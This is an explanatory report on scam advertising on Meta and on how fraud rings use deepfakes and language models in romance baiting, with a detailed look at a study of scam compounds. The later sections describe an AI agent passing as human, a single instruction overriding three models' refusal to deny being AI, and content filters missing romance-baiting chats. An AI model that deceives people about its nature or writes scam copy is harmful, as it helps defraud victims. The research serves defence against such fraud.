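The affiliates who found victims for the Scam Empire call centres bought advertisements on sites including Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns along with WhatsApp. In November and December 2025, the news agency Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta's staff tried to measure the company's scam advertising business. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the stories.

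### The leaked estimates and Meta's reply

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The category included illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious medical products, so it is much too broad to estimate investment fraud.

Staff also estimated that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from a narrower category, "higher risk" scam advertisements, which showed clear signs of fraud. They estimated that these appeared on users' screens 15 billion times a day. Meta has more than three billion daily users, so the average user saw fewer than five a day. The two estimates imply that Meta earned about an eighth of a cent each time one appeared.

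Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a Meta security manager, later told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3% to 4% of revenue in 2024. Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so that share would be $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. Meta has a reasonable objection to the $16 billion figure, but its own estimate is close to the $7 billion in the documents.

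Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser automatically only if that estimate was at least 95%. Under other rules, a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500.

### Why a high threshold pays

A high threshold for banning advertisers protects honest businesses, but it also protects the platform's income from fraudsters. Suppose the software rates 1,000 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent, and each spends $1,000. If the rating is accurate, 800 are fraudsters and 200 are honest. A platform that bans advertisers only when they are at least 95% likely to be fraudulent keeps all 1,000 and earns $1 million, $800,000 of it from fraudsters. If it lowered the threshold to 75%, it would lose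 the whole $1 million and wrongly ban the 200 honest businesses.

The platform's accounts do not include victims' losses. The larger Scam Empire operation took about $9,200 from the average victim, and the network paid affiliates about $1,000 per victim. An affiliate that at least broke even would therefore have brought the call centres $9,200 or more for every $1,000 it spent on advertising. At that rate, the 800 fraudsters would take at least $7.4 million from the public. Many scams, such as fake shops, probably take much less per advertising dollar.

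A threshold also implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm from leaving a fraudster in place and *B* the harm from banning an honest business. Banning does less harm on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when *B* is 19 times *H*. The threshold therefore makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. That comparison is hard to defend when the business can appeal and the fraudsters may be taking people's retirement savings.

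In 2024, Meta began making suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win its advertising auctions, a measure it called "penalty bids". Stone said that scam reports fell in tests and advertising revenue declined slightly. But a call centre that takes $9,200 from the average victim can afford to pay its affiliates more, and Meta keeps the extra money it charges.

Meta applied the penalty to Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, after finding that more than half of the company's advertisements broke its rules on deceptive practices. Reuters later looked for the company's registered headquarters and found that the address did not exist. Meta says it has since cut ties with the company.

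Managers also limited how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company. In the first half of 2025, the limit was 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam advertisements, so the team could have cut at most about 4% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

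Meta's experience in China suggests that it could do more. In 2024 staff calculated that about 19% of the company's $18.4 billion in Chinese advertising revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

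### Advertiser verification in Taiwan and Singapore

Advertiser verification means checking an advertiser's identity before accepting its advertisements. Without it, someone Meta has banned can open a new account with another email address and an invented birthdate.

Taiwan ordered platforms in 2023 to verify people who advertise financial products. When Meta was slow to satisfy regulators, they extended the rule to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

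Taiwan's digital ministry says scam advertisements involving investments fell by 96% in about a year, and those impersonating someone fell by 94%. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Meta measured the short-term effect of verification, while Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan advertisements, opened a reporting portal and worked with private companies to detect scams. If the ministry's count is sound, the 96% fall resulted from all these measures combined.

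Such counts can mislead when a regulator relies on the platform's own search tool. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the celebrity names and keywords people used to look for scams in its public Ad Library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the advertisements from Facebook and Instagram. But the deletions made the searches a poor guide to the scams that remained. Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared.

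Singapore also requires verification, and in September 2025 its police ordered Meta to use facial recognition and other measures against Facebook scams that impersonate government office-holders. Meta could be fined up to S$1 million if it does not comply. Facial recognition that compares faces with photographs of known politicians could catch a deepfake of a minister, but it would miss an invented trading expert or a fake newspaper article with no photograph. By the end of 2025, Singapore's home affairs ministry was asking Meta for a formal explanation of its record on scams and planning to broaden the measures.

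### Europe, Britain and Australia

Other governments have divided the responsibility between platforms and banks in different ways.

| Law | Who must do what | Penalty or cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks, including scams | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Preliminary finding against Meta, December 2026 |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Banks must refund victims of fraudsters who pose as the bank | The bank pays the refund | Final vote due 14 December 2026 |
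| UK reimbursement rules | Banks must refund customers tricked into sending money | Up to £85,000 per claim, shared by the two banks | In force since October 2024 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms must act against illegal content, including fraud | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Duties on users' posts in force since March 2025 |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, phone companies and platforms must prevent, detect and disrupt scams | Fines that can exceed A$50 million | Passed February 2025; applies to industries the government designates |

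The EU has challenged Meta most directly. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess tactics such as AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to improve how it identifies who is behind advertisements, for example through verification, make reporting easier, and exchange warnings with banks.

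Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million advertisements in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That count is evidence that Meta acts against scams, but it doesn't measure what share of them Meta catches. Meta can still respond to the Commission before any final decision. Meta's 2025 revenue topped $200 billion, so a 6% fine could exceed $12 billion, more than a year of the scam revenue in the leaked estimates. The documents show that Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

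Rules for banks depend heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment. In October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case of a Polish woman who had typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website, which let a thief transfer about €700. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, but can try to recover the money from the customer afterwards. Most victims of investment fraud make the payments themselves, so this protection does not cover them.

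The new EU payment rules extend refunds to some people who authorised a payment. The member states' governments approved the rules by 27 votes to 0 in October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes a refund within 15 business days, with conditions, when the fraudster posed as the customer's bank. This refund might not have helped Annika Gustafson, the Swedish retiree, because "Anthony" posed as an adviser at a trading platform. The rules also require payment companies to share fraud data with each other, which could help by exposing an account that has already received money from other victims. IT Finanzmagazin's *Die PSR verlangt Betrugsdatenaustausch, doch in Deutschland fehlt die Koordination* (2026) warns that Germany lacks the coordination to make this work.

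Britain's refund rules cover investment fraud, but only when the victim sends the money to someone else's account at a British bank or payment company. A victim who first moves savings to their own account at a crypto exchange, as many fraudsters instruct, may get nothing. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its customers. The platform that sold the advertisement pays nothing. The Online Safety Act separately requires the largest services to act against paid fraudulent advertisements, but this duty can't take effect until the regulator, Ofcom, decides which services it covers and writes a code of practice.

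Australia's framework puts banks, phone companies and platforms under the same law. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but refunds are not automatic.

EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would have to repay banks that had refunded the victims. Meta's staff once calculated that liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion.

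Full liability would reverse the incentive in the earlier example. If a platform had to repay $9,200 for every fraudster who spent $1,000, it would lose money on average on any advertiser with more than an 11% chance of being fraudulent (1,000 ÷ 9,200). It would therefore have reason to ban a group in which four out of five advertisers were honest. Limiting liability to fraud the platform already knows about avoids much of that problem, but somebody has to find and report each advertisement first, possibly after people have lost money.

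### Lawsuits in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Victims can sue the fraudster who wrote an advertisement if they can find him, but they usually cannot sue the website that showed it. The law does not protect a platform from federal criminal charges or from liability for content that it helped to create.

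Meta's AI tools may contribute to scam advertising. In November 2025 Horwitz tested Meta's controls by asking in advertisements whether people wanted a return of 10% a week, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. He bought the advertisements through agencies in Meta's partner directory, after telling the agencies that he did not intend to follow the rules. Meta's Advantage+ feature used AI to suggest ten new versions. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and an offer of a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz rejected the new versions because some of the claims were false. His original advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries.

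Santa Clara County in California used this test when it sued Meta in May 2026. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) argues that Meta's tools can and do produce misleading content. The county accuses Meta of false advertising and unfair business practices and seeks restitution, damages and a court order, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). If the county can show that Meta's AI wrote the misleading part of real scam advertisements, Section 230 may not protect the company. Horwitz's experiment shows that Meta's AI could write such content, but he never published the AI's versions, and nobody lost money.

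Three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois made a similar argument in September 2026. They say they lost money to crypto scams and that Meta helped to create, place and target the advertisements (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). They want to represent other victims, but by early October no court had certified the case as a class action (Levine, 2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*).

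Targeting is also central to a lawsuit by Sean Evans, who alleges that Meta steered crypto fraud victims towards fake recovery services (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). This is plausible because, according to the leaked documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. Meta's system treats the click as a sign of interest. A court would still have to decide whether choosing who sees an advertisement is part of publishing it, which Section 230 protects.

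Other plaintiffs rely on Meta's promises. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Calise v. Meta* that Section 230 did not bar users from claiming that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against scam advertisements. Such cases can depend on the wording of Meta's terms of service. In one, Meta argued that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

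Meta has a good chance of defeating at least some of these lawsuits. Two financial professionals sued it because scammers had impersonated them in advertisements for pump-and-dump schemes. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling". The Consumer Federation of America, which is also suing, argues that Section 230 does not give Meta sweeping immunity. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, citing Reuters' reporting, and Meta also denies those allegations.

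### The case against stricter rules

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2% of 2024 revenue, and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce revenue by up to another 4.8%. But part of that lost revenue would be money from fraud, which a company can hardly claim as a cost of obeying the law. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

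Meta has since moved in this direction. It planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but cancelled the announcement, according to one of the Reuters stories, reprinted in Carrier Management (2025). In March 2026, Meta said that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, and that it expected the other 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops (Meta, 2026). On revenue of $200 billion, the unverified 10% would be about $20 billion, nearly three times what staff thought Meta earned from high-risk scams. The target will therefore help only if Meta accurately judges which advertisers are low-risk.

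Verification is a useful sign of honesty, but verified advertisers also commit fraud. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. In China, Meta found that half of the $240 million in annualised advertising from newly verified agencies broke its rules. A consultancy that Meta hired reported that fake and stolen accounts are widespread there, and that fraudulent advertisers use AI to make fake documents in case Meta tries to verify them.

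There is much less evidence about wrongful removals. Meta's revenue limit covered legitimate advertisements that its staff blocked by mistake, so managers must have expected some, but Meta has not published an error rate that would show how many honest businesses a lower threshold would hurt. A mistake does less harm to an honest business if the platform pauses its account until the owner proves who they are, rather than banning it.

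Meta's rules can also be too narrow. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, the company's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included offers of 80% off designer clothes, which could conceivably be genuine, and job advertisements from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

The evidence is strongest for displacement from one country to another. After Taiwan's rule took effect, Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements more often to people elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. When Horwitz used the system as an advertiser, it blocked him from targeting Taiwan or Singapore but accepted the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil. The 96% fall that Taiwan reports may therefore overstate how much fraud the rule prevented worldwide.

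If Meta became stricter, some fraudsters would probably look for another platform with weak checks, but it is less clear how many would move. Meta's staff concluded from fraudsters' online discussions that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google, which began verifying all its advertisers in 2020. The staff did not explain why. BEUC, a European consumer group, wants the EU to investigate other large platforms as well.

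When rules in one country divert scams to others, that is a better argument for extending the rules to more countries than for having none. Meta's staff reached a similar conclusion in notes for Zuckerberg, warning that the countries receiving the diverted scams would probably crack down too.

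## Language models and face-swapping in romance baiting

Romance baiting often begins with a text message from a stranger who claims to have the wrong number. Hong Kong police say a ring in the city's Hung Hom district made first contact this way, posing as an attractive woman. On 9 October 2024 they raided its base in an industrial building and arrested 21 men and six women. Yeung reports in *Deepfake romance scam raked in $46 million from men across Asia* that police put the victims' losses at more than US$46 million.

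### Two Hong Kong rings

The victims were men from Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore and India, among other places. In RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024), a senior officer, Fang Chi-kin, said the ring sent them AI-generated photos of a woman with good looks, career and qualifications. The men also had video calls with her. According to Lo, in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*, the callers used deepfake software to replace their own faces with those of attractive women.

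A video call used to be a sensible way to check on a stranger, and someone who kept avoiding one was probably lying. In this case, the calls seem to have reassured the victims. Most of the ring's members were men, so without face-swapping software the ring would have needed women to appear on camera.

The rest of the method was older. Police published parts of a training manual that instructed members to learn a victim's outlook and invent a character to match. They would then confide a made-up failure in love or business, and later describe a future together, before pushing the victim to invest. The money went into a fake crypto platform that the ring had allegedly built with specialists overseas.

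The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* describes six of the suspects as university graduates whom the ring allegedly recruited to set up such platforms. According to The Standard's *Police arrest 27 for deepfake love scams totaling 360m*, other recruits had thought they were taking clerical jobs, and some stayed for the money.

The ring operated for about a year, so losses of $46 million would average about $142,000 a month for each of the 27 people arrested. The comparable figure from the leaked records of the Israeli/European call centres is about $10,000 per employee. Police said the top name on the ring's performance board had made $266,000 in a month, which is less than twice the average. Either the ring had many more members than police caught, or nearly all of them were exceptionally successful, or the estimate of losses is too high. Police gave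 their figures at a press conference five days after the raid, when they were holding the suspects for conspiracy to defraud and possessing offensive weapons, and no court had tested the allegations.

In a smaller case that has gone further, police arrested 31 people, including a footballer from the Hong Kong Premier League, over two scam centres in the Kowloon Bay district. They have charged 14 of them with conspiracy to defraud. The Witness, a Hong Kong court news outlet, reports that the case involves more than HK$34 million (about US$4.4 million). In early 2026 a magistrate adjourned the case to 29 April so that prosecutors could prepare to move it to the District Court.

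Groups overseas controlled the fake platforms in that case and allegedly left the Hong Kong ring 40% to 50% of the takings, according to The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam*. The affiliates who supplied phone numbers to the Israeli/European call centres received about 11% of what the average victim paid. The Hong Kong ring supplied people who already trusted a supposed girlfriend, and its larger share gives some idea of how much that trust is worth to a fraudster and how much there is to gain by producing it with software.

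### Haotian AI and the market for faces

A fraud ring can buy face-swapping software instead of developing it. Research by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), cited by The Record, found more than ten sellers of deepfake software serving criminal groups on Telegram. UNODC (2024) also reported that mentions of deepfake content aimed at such groups rose by more than 600% in the first half of 2024 on the platforms it monitored. Because this is a count of messages, sellers can raise it by repeating the same advertisement, even if they gain no customers.

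Haotian AI, one of the best-documented sellers of face-swapping software, says its headquarters are in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. During a video call, its software replaces the user's face with another that has the same expression and sends the result to the person at the other end. This lets a man play a woman, or one worker play several people, but someone still has to sit at the camera, talk and react during every call.

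*Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), an investigation of the seller by the security company TEHTRIS, describes a website, a shopfront and a network of Telegram groups that offered demonstrations and technical help. One advertisement priced the real-time version at 1,280 USDT (about $1,280 in cryptocurrency) and promised in-person installation in Phnom Penh, which would suit Cambodia's many scam compounds. Some of the seller's other messages appeared to address romance baiters directly.

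Buyers paid through Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian marketplace that held their crypto until they confirmed delivery. Criminals who don't trust one another need such a service. OCCRP's *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* cites estimates that more than $24 billion passed through the marketplace in four years, much of it for fraud tools and money laundering. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels in May 2025. That October, the US Treasury's FinCEN barred American banks from handling accounts for the wider Huione Group.

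Haotian AI was still available after it lost its marketplace. In 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained a copy after weeks of negotiation with the sellers. 404 Media's *HELLO BOSS* describes a Microsoft Teams call on which another person, using a gaming laptop, appeared with the reporter's face. The face stayed convincing when he pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. People who suspect a deepfake are often advised to ask the caller to put a hand in front of their face. A caller who passes that test may still be a fake, though one demonstration doesn't show how often the software fails in ordinary use.

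The developers built the software to work with WhatsApp, Microsoft Teams, Zoom, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, according to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, which quotes 404 Media's article. TEHTRIS found that the seller's crypto wallets often received payments of 200 to 9,000 USDT, so some customers may have spent several times the advertised price.

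Haotian AI's descriptions of itself are also sales material. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* quotes an advertisement that boasted of "hundreds of programmers", and TEHTRIS could not verify a claim of 20 years of research. TEHTRIS nevertheless accepts that the seller's chatbots can manage hundreds of victims at once, so that fraudsters no longer need to recruit people to keep up the conversations. It bases this on diagrams it drew from archives, screenshots and Telegram groups, and it sells protection against such attacks. People who have worked in scam compounds describe less advanced technology.

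### ChatGPT in the scam compounds

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 were more senior and included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample is not random. Also, someone who has escaped from a compound may not know what its managers have bought since.

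The researchers closely examined one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing figures confirmed by its personnel department. They found that 87% of the staff made first contact with strangers or built the relationship afterwards. The other 13%, about 39 people, managed the operation, ran the technology, laundered the money and got victims to invest. The paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general, although it comes from a single division. The handover from junior to senior staff is much better supported, because 127 of the 145 insiders described it. The Georgian call centre in the Scam Empire files divided its work the same way.

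Most of the junior work is typing from a script. Workers had to find out a person's age, job, family background, daily routine and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry. Managers chose that trade because few men would ask about the details and because it made her seem too well off to want anyone's money.

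Starting in late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers pasted in a rough draft and asked ChatGPT to make it sound like an upper-class professional or to translate it into Spanish, Arabic or another language they didn't know. They also pasted in the victim's messages and asked for a reply. Thirty of the 34 mentioned VPNs, which hide a user's location. Workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

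At least three quarters of the 34 also described brief video calls in which workers used face-swapping to "verify" that they were the person in the photos. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once.

Machine translation existed long before ChatGPT, but its clumsy phrasing could give a fraudster away. In the Ontario experiment, people put more money into scams whose text and pitch researchers had polished with AI. A compound that uses AI this way for every message can target people whose language nobody there speaks. This is probably the clearest benefit language models have brought romance baiters so far, though the interviews don't show how much extra money it brought in.

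None of the insiders described a system that built the whole relationship by itself, let alone one that carried out the entire fraud. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying a developer to run a model for every conversation. (A ChatGPT subscription has a flat monthly price, but a company that connects its own software to a model pays for each piece of text.)

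Bosses also reserved the final stage, when the victim is persuaded to hand over money, for their most skilled people. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. One victim told the researchers that she had refused to invest for a long time, saying it was risky. The fraudster praised her caution and apologised for making her uncomfortable. Later he asked her to help manage his own account, let her decide how much to put in, and began to talk about moving to the same city. He had to judge when to retreat and which smaller request she would accept, and senior staff did not want to leave those decisions to a machine.

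### A seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the junior workers' job. They asked volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each of two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The volunteers thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online, and the researchers told them about the AI only at the end. An ethics board had approved the deception.

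An ordinary chatbot answers long messages instantly and never writes first, which would have revealed that it was not human. The researchers therefore added software that made the agent slower, less polished and more forthcoming, and gave it a record of earlier days. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

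| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the AI | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Slightly higher for the AI | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | Slightly higher for the AI | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI | 0.007 |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human | Not given |

The *p*-value of 0.007 means that if people trusted the two partners equally, chance would produce a difference this large about seven times in a thousand. Testing several scales makes a chance finding more likely, but the results for emotional and overall trust would remain significant even after a strict correction for five tests. The volunteers trusted this AI agent more than these particular human partners.

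The human partners were university staff who had received six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Compound workers train for weeks and face violence if they miss their quotas. The researchers acknowledge that real fraudsters might have done better. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which was always available during its waking hours and tried to revive conversations that had gone quiet. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive". The trial may therefore have measured attentiveness as much as skill. Software has an advantage in attentiveness over a university employee with other things to do, but perhaps a smaller one over a captive worker on a long shift.

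Only 22 people completed the trial, most of them from a university community. Another ten dropped out, citing a lack of time or interest. Each volunteer rated both partners, so an unusually trusting person would have raised both scores. But some of those who dropped out may have found the AI tiresome. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the share who installed the AI's app would have been about 31% instead of 46%, and the share who installed the human's would have been about 13%.

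The app result is weaker than the percentages suggest. About ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's. Because the same people received both requests, only those who answered them differently show which partner was more persuasive. If the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's and none only to the human's, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody agreed to both, the split was ten to four, which chance would match or exceed about 18% of the time. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but they give only the totals, which don't show how many people agreed to both requests.

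The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. Two days earlier, the AI had mentioned helping a friend improve that tool, so its request sounded like a favour for someone the volunteer knew. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool itself, or the AI's better story.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to expect no harm. The researchers themselves describe the 46% as a measure of trust, not a prediction of how many people would lose money.

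After the last day, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Guessing would produce a score that good less than once in 10,000 trials, so the AI must have behaved in a recognisably different way. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, because people often see warning signs only after they learn of a deception, but hindsight can't explain why nearly everybody picked the right partner.

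During the week, though, the volunteers explained those differences away. One asked her partner whether he was using AI and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The agent once forgot a participant's name and smoothed it over by claiming to be forgetful. A warning that the other person might be an AI could therefore help, at least for people who take it seriously before they grow fond of anyone. Real victims would have more trouble spotting an AI than the volunteers did, because they have no second partner for comparison.

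### Why friendly talk passes the filters

The AI agent had to claim to be human, which developers train their models not to do. Gressel and colleagues found that one sentence of instruction was enough to override this training. They gave the same persona to three hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. They asked each model in five ways whether it was an AI, sometimes adding that the deception was unethical, and repeated every question 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

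A model in this position can't identify the person it is talking to. A game designer might give it the same instruction for players who know they are talking to a character. Still, a developer could require a model to drop any role when someone sincerely asks, and accept that this will spoil some games. All three models have successors, which may respond differently.

The researchers also tested content filters, programs that check text for harmful material. They couldn't ethically send victims' real messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for realism. The conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, which is where a compound worker's part of the job usually ends. For comparison, the model also wrote tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. The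 table gives the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

| Conversations (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Llama Guard caught most of the other scams, in which the fraudster makes threats or demands money back. The OpenAI and Google filters, which look mainly for abusive language, missed all of them. All three filters flagged a few of the 250 romance-baiting conversations, but the researchers read the flagged messages and judged every flag mistaken. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

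OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one of the ordinary chats. A filter that flags conversations for the wrong reason can still be useful if it reliably flags one kind more often than another. But each romance-baiting conversation had at least 210 turns, and one flagged message was enough for a conversation to count. The whole difference might be explained by the ordinary chats being shorter or less flirtatious, if they were. A fair test would compare the romance-baiting conversations with honest ones that are equally long and affectionate.

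The test would be hard to pass because the fraud lies in the sender's false identity and in a later request, often made by a different person on a different app. A filter that reads one message at a time would have only a friendly message to assess.

Even an accurate filter would give mostly false warnings if fraud were rare. Suppose one in 1,000 affectionate conversations is fraudulent, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 92% of its warnings would be false. A developer could use such a filter to choose which conversations to review, but not to close accounts automatically.

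Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows a conversation over weeks and looks for a pattern, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. This could work on a messaging service that carries the whole conversation and can read the messages, but compounds move victims to encrypted apps early on. The developer of a language model would also struggle to see the pattern when senior staff take over the conversation before money comes up.

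The researchers also suggest that a suspicious person could give their chat partner a task that humans do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting. This might expose a fully automated partner, at least until models improve at the task, but it would not expose a compound worker who pastes messages into ChatGPT and could do the counting themselves.

### Whether software is cheaper than captive workers

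Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour cost less than a language model, a comparison based on prices in 2024 and early 2025. The paper gives no figures for either cost. The cost of a model is fairly easy to estimate because developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. For each reply, the model processes its instructions and the recent conversation again, so most of the cost is for this input.

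Suppose a victim receives 50 replies a day and the model reads 4,000 tokens before each one, or six million tokens a month. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet read and $15 per million that it wrote, so each victim would cost about $19 a month. Replacing a compound worker who handles 30 victims at once would therefore cost about $570 a month. The boss of a compound pays for a captive worker's food, bed and guards, but may charge the worker inflated prices for some of it. One insider received a bill for "breathing seaside air". Such a worker could plausibly have cost the boss less than $570 a month.

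Prices have since fallen a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small model released in August 2025, cost $0.05 per million tokens read, a sixtieth of the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the same assumptions, replacing the worker would cost about $10 a month, less than any compound needs to feed and guard someone. GPT-5 nano may write less engaging messages than the model in the trial, but a syndicate could pay several times as much for a better model and still save money. Even if cost was the main obstacle in early 2025, it probably no longer is.

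Cost may never have been the whole explanation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Southeast Asia* cites a UNODC estimate that the region's scam centres make just under $40 billion a year in profit with a workforce in the hundreds of thousands. If the workforce is 300,000, that is about $133,000 per person, or $3.3 million a month for a division of 300. At early 2025 prices, replacing the 261 people in that division who handle the conversations would have cost about $149,000 a month, less than 5% of the profit. Bosses who expected a model to bring in even 5% more money should have been willing to pay for it. They may have doubted that it would, or seen little reason to risk a system that was already very profitable. The profit and workforce estimates are rough, but profit per person would have to be far lower to change this conclusion.

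A syndicate that automates with a hosted model also risks having the AI company close its account, a risk it doesn't face with captive workers. An open-weight model would avoid that problem. Some of the insiders were AI specialists, which suggests that some syndicates already employ people who could run one.

Gressel and colleagues think full automation is coming, partly because police raids will make large compounds harder to run. Over the last year of their interviews, they saw more automation of first contact and early trust-building. But the interviews ended in 2025, too early to show how bosses have responded to cheaper models. The 2026 reporting on Haotian AI shows that sellers still find buyers for a product that needs a person in front of the camera. This is consistent with a business in which people and software work together, but it is weak evidence about the text conversations,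 where a model could replace workers most easily.

Cheaper software could reduce the demand for trafficked workers, which would be a great good in itself, but it might not reduce the fraud. A syndicate that needs less labour for each conversation can also pursue people whom compounds now drop for having too little money or replying too rarely. Much of what outsiders know about the compounds comes from workers who got out, so a syndicate that replaced its workers with software would leave fewer people able to describe it.

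## Leaked and uncensored models, from LLaMA to WormGPT

When one of Meta's language models leaked in early 2023, concern grew about criminals running such models on their own computers, where no developer can stop them.

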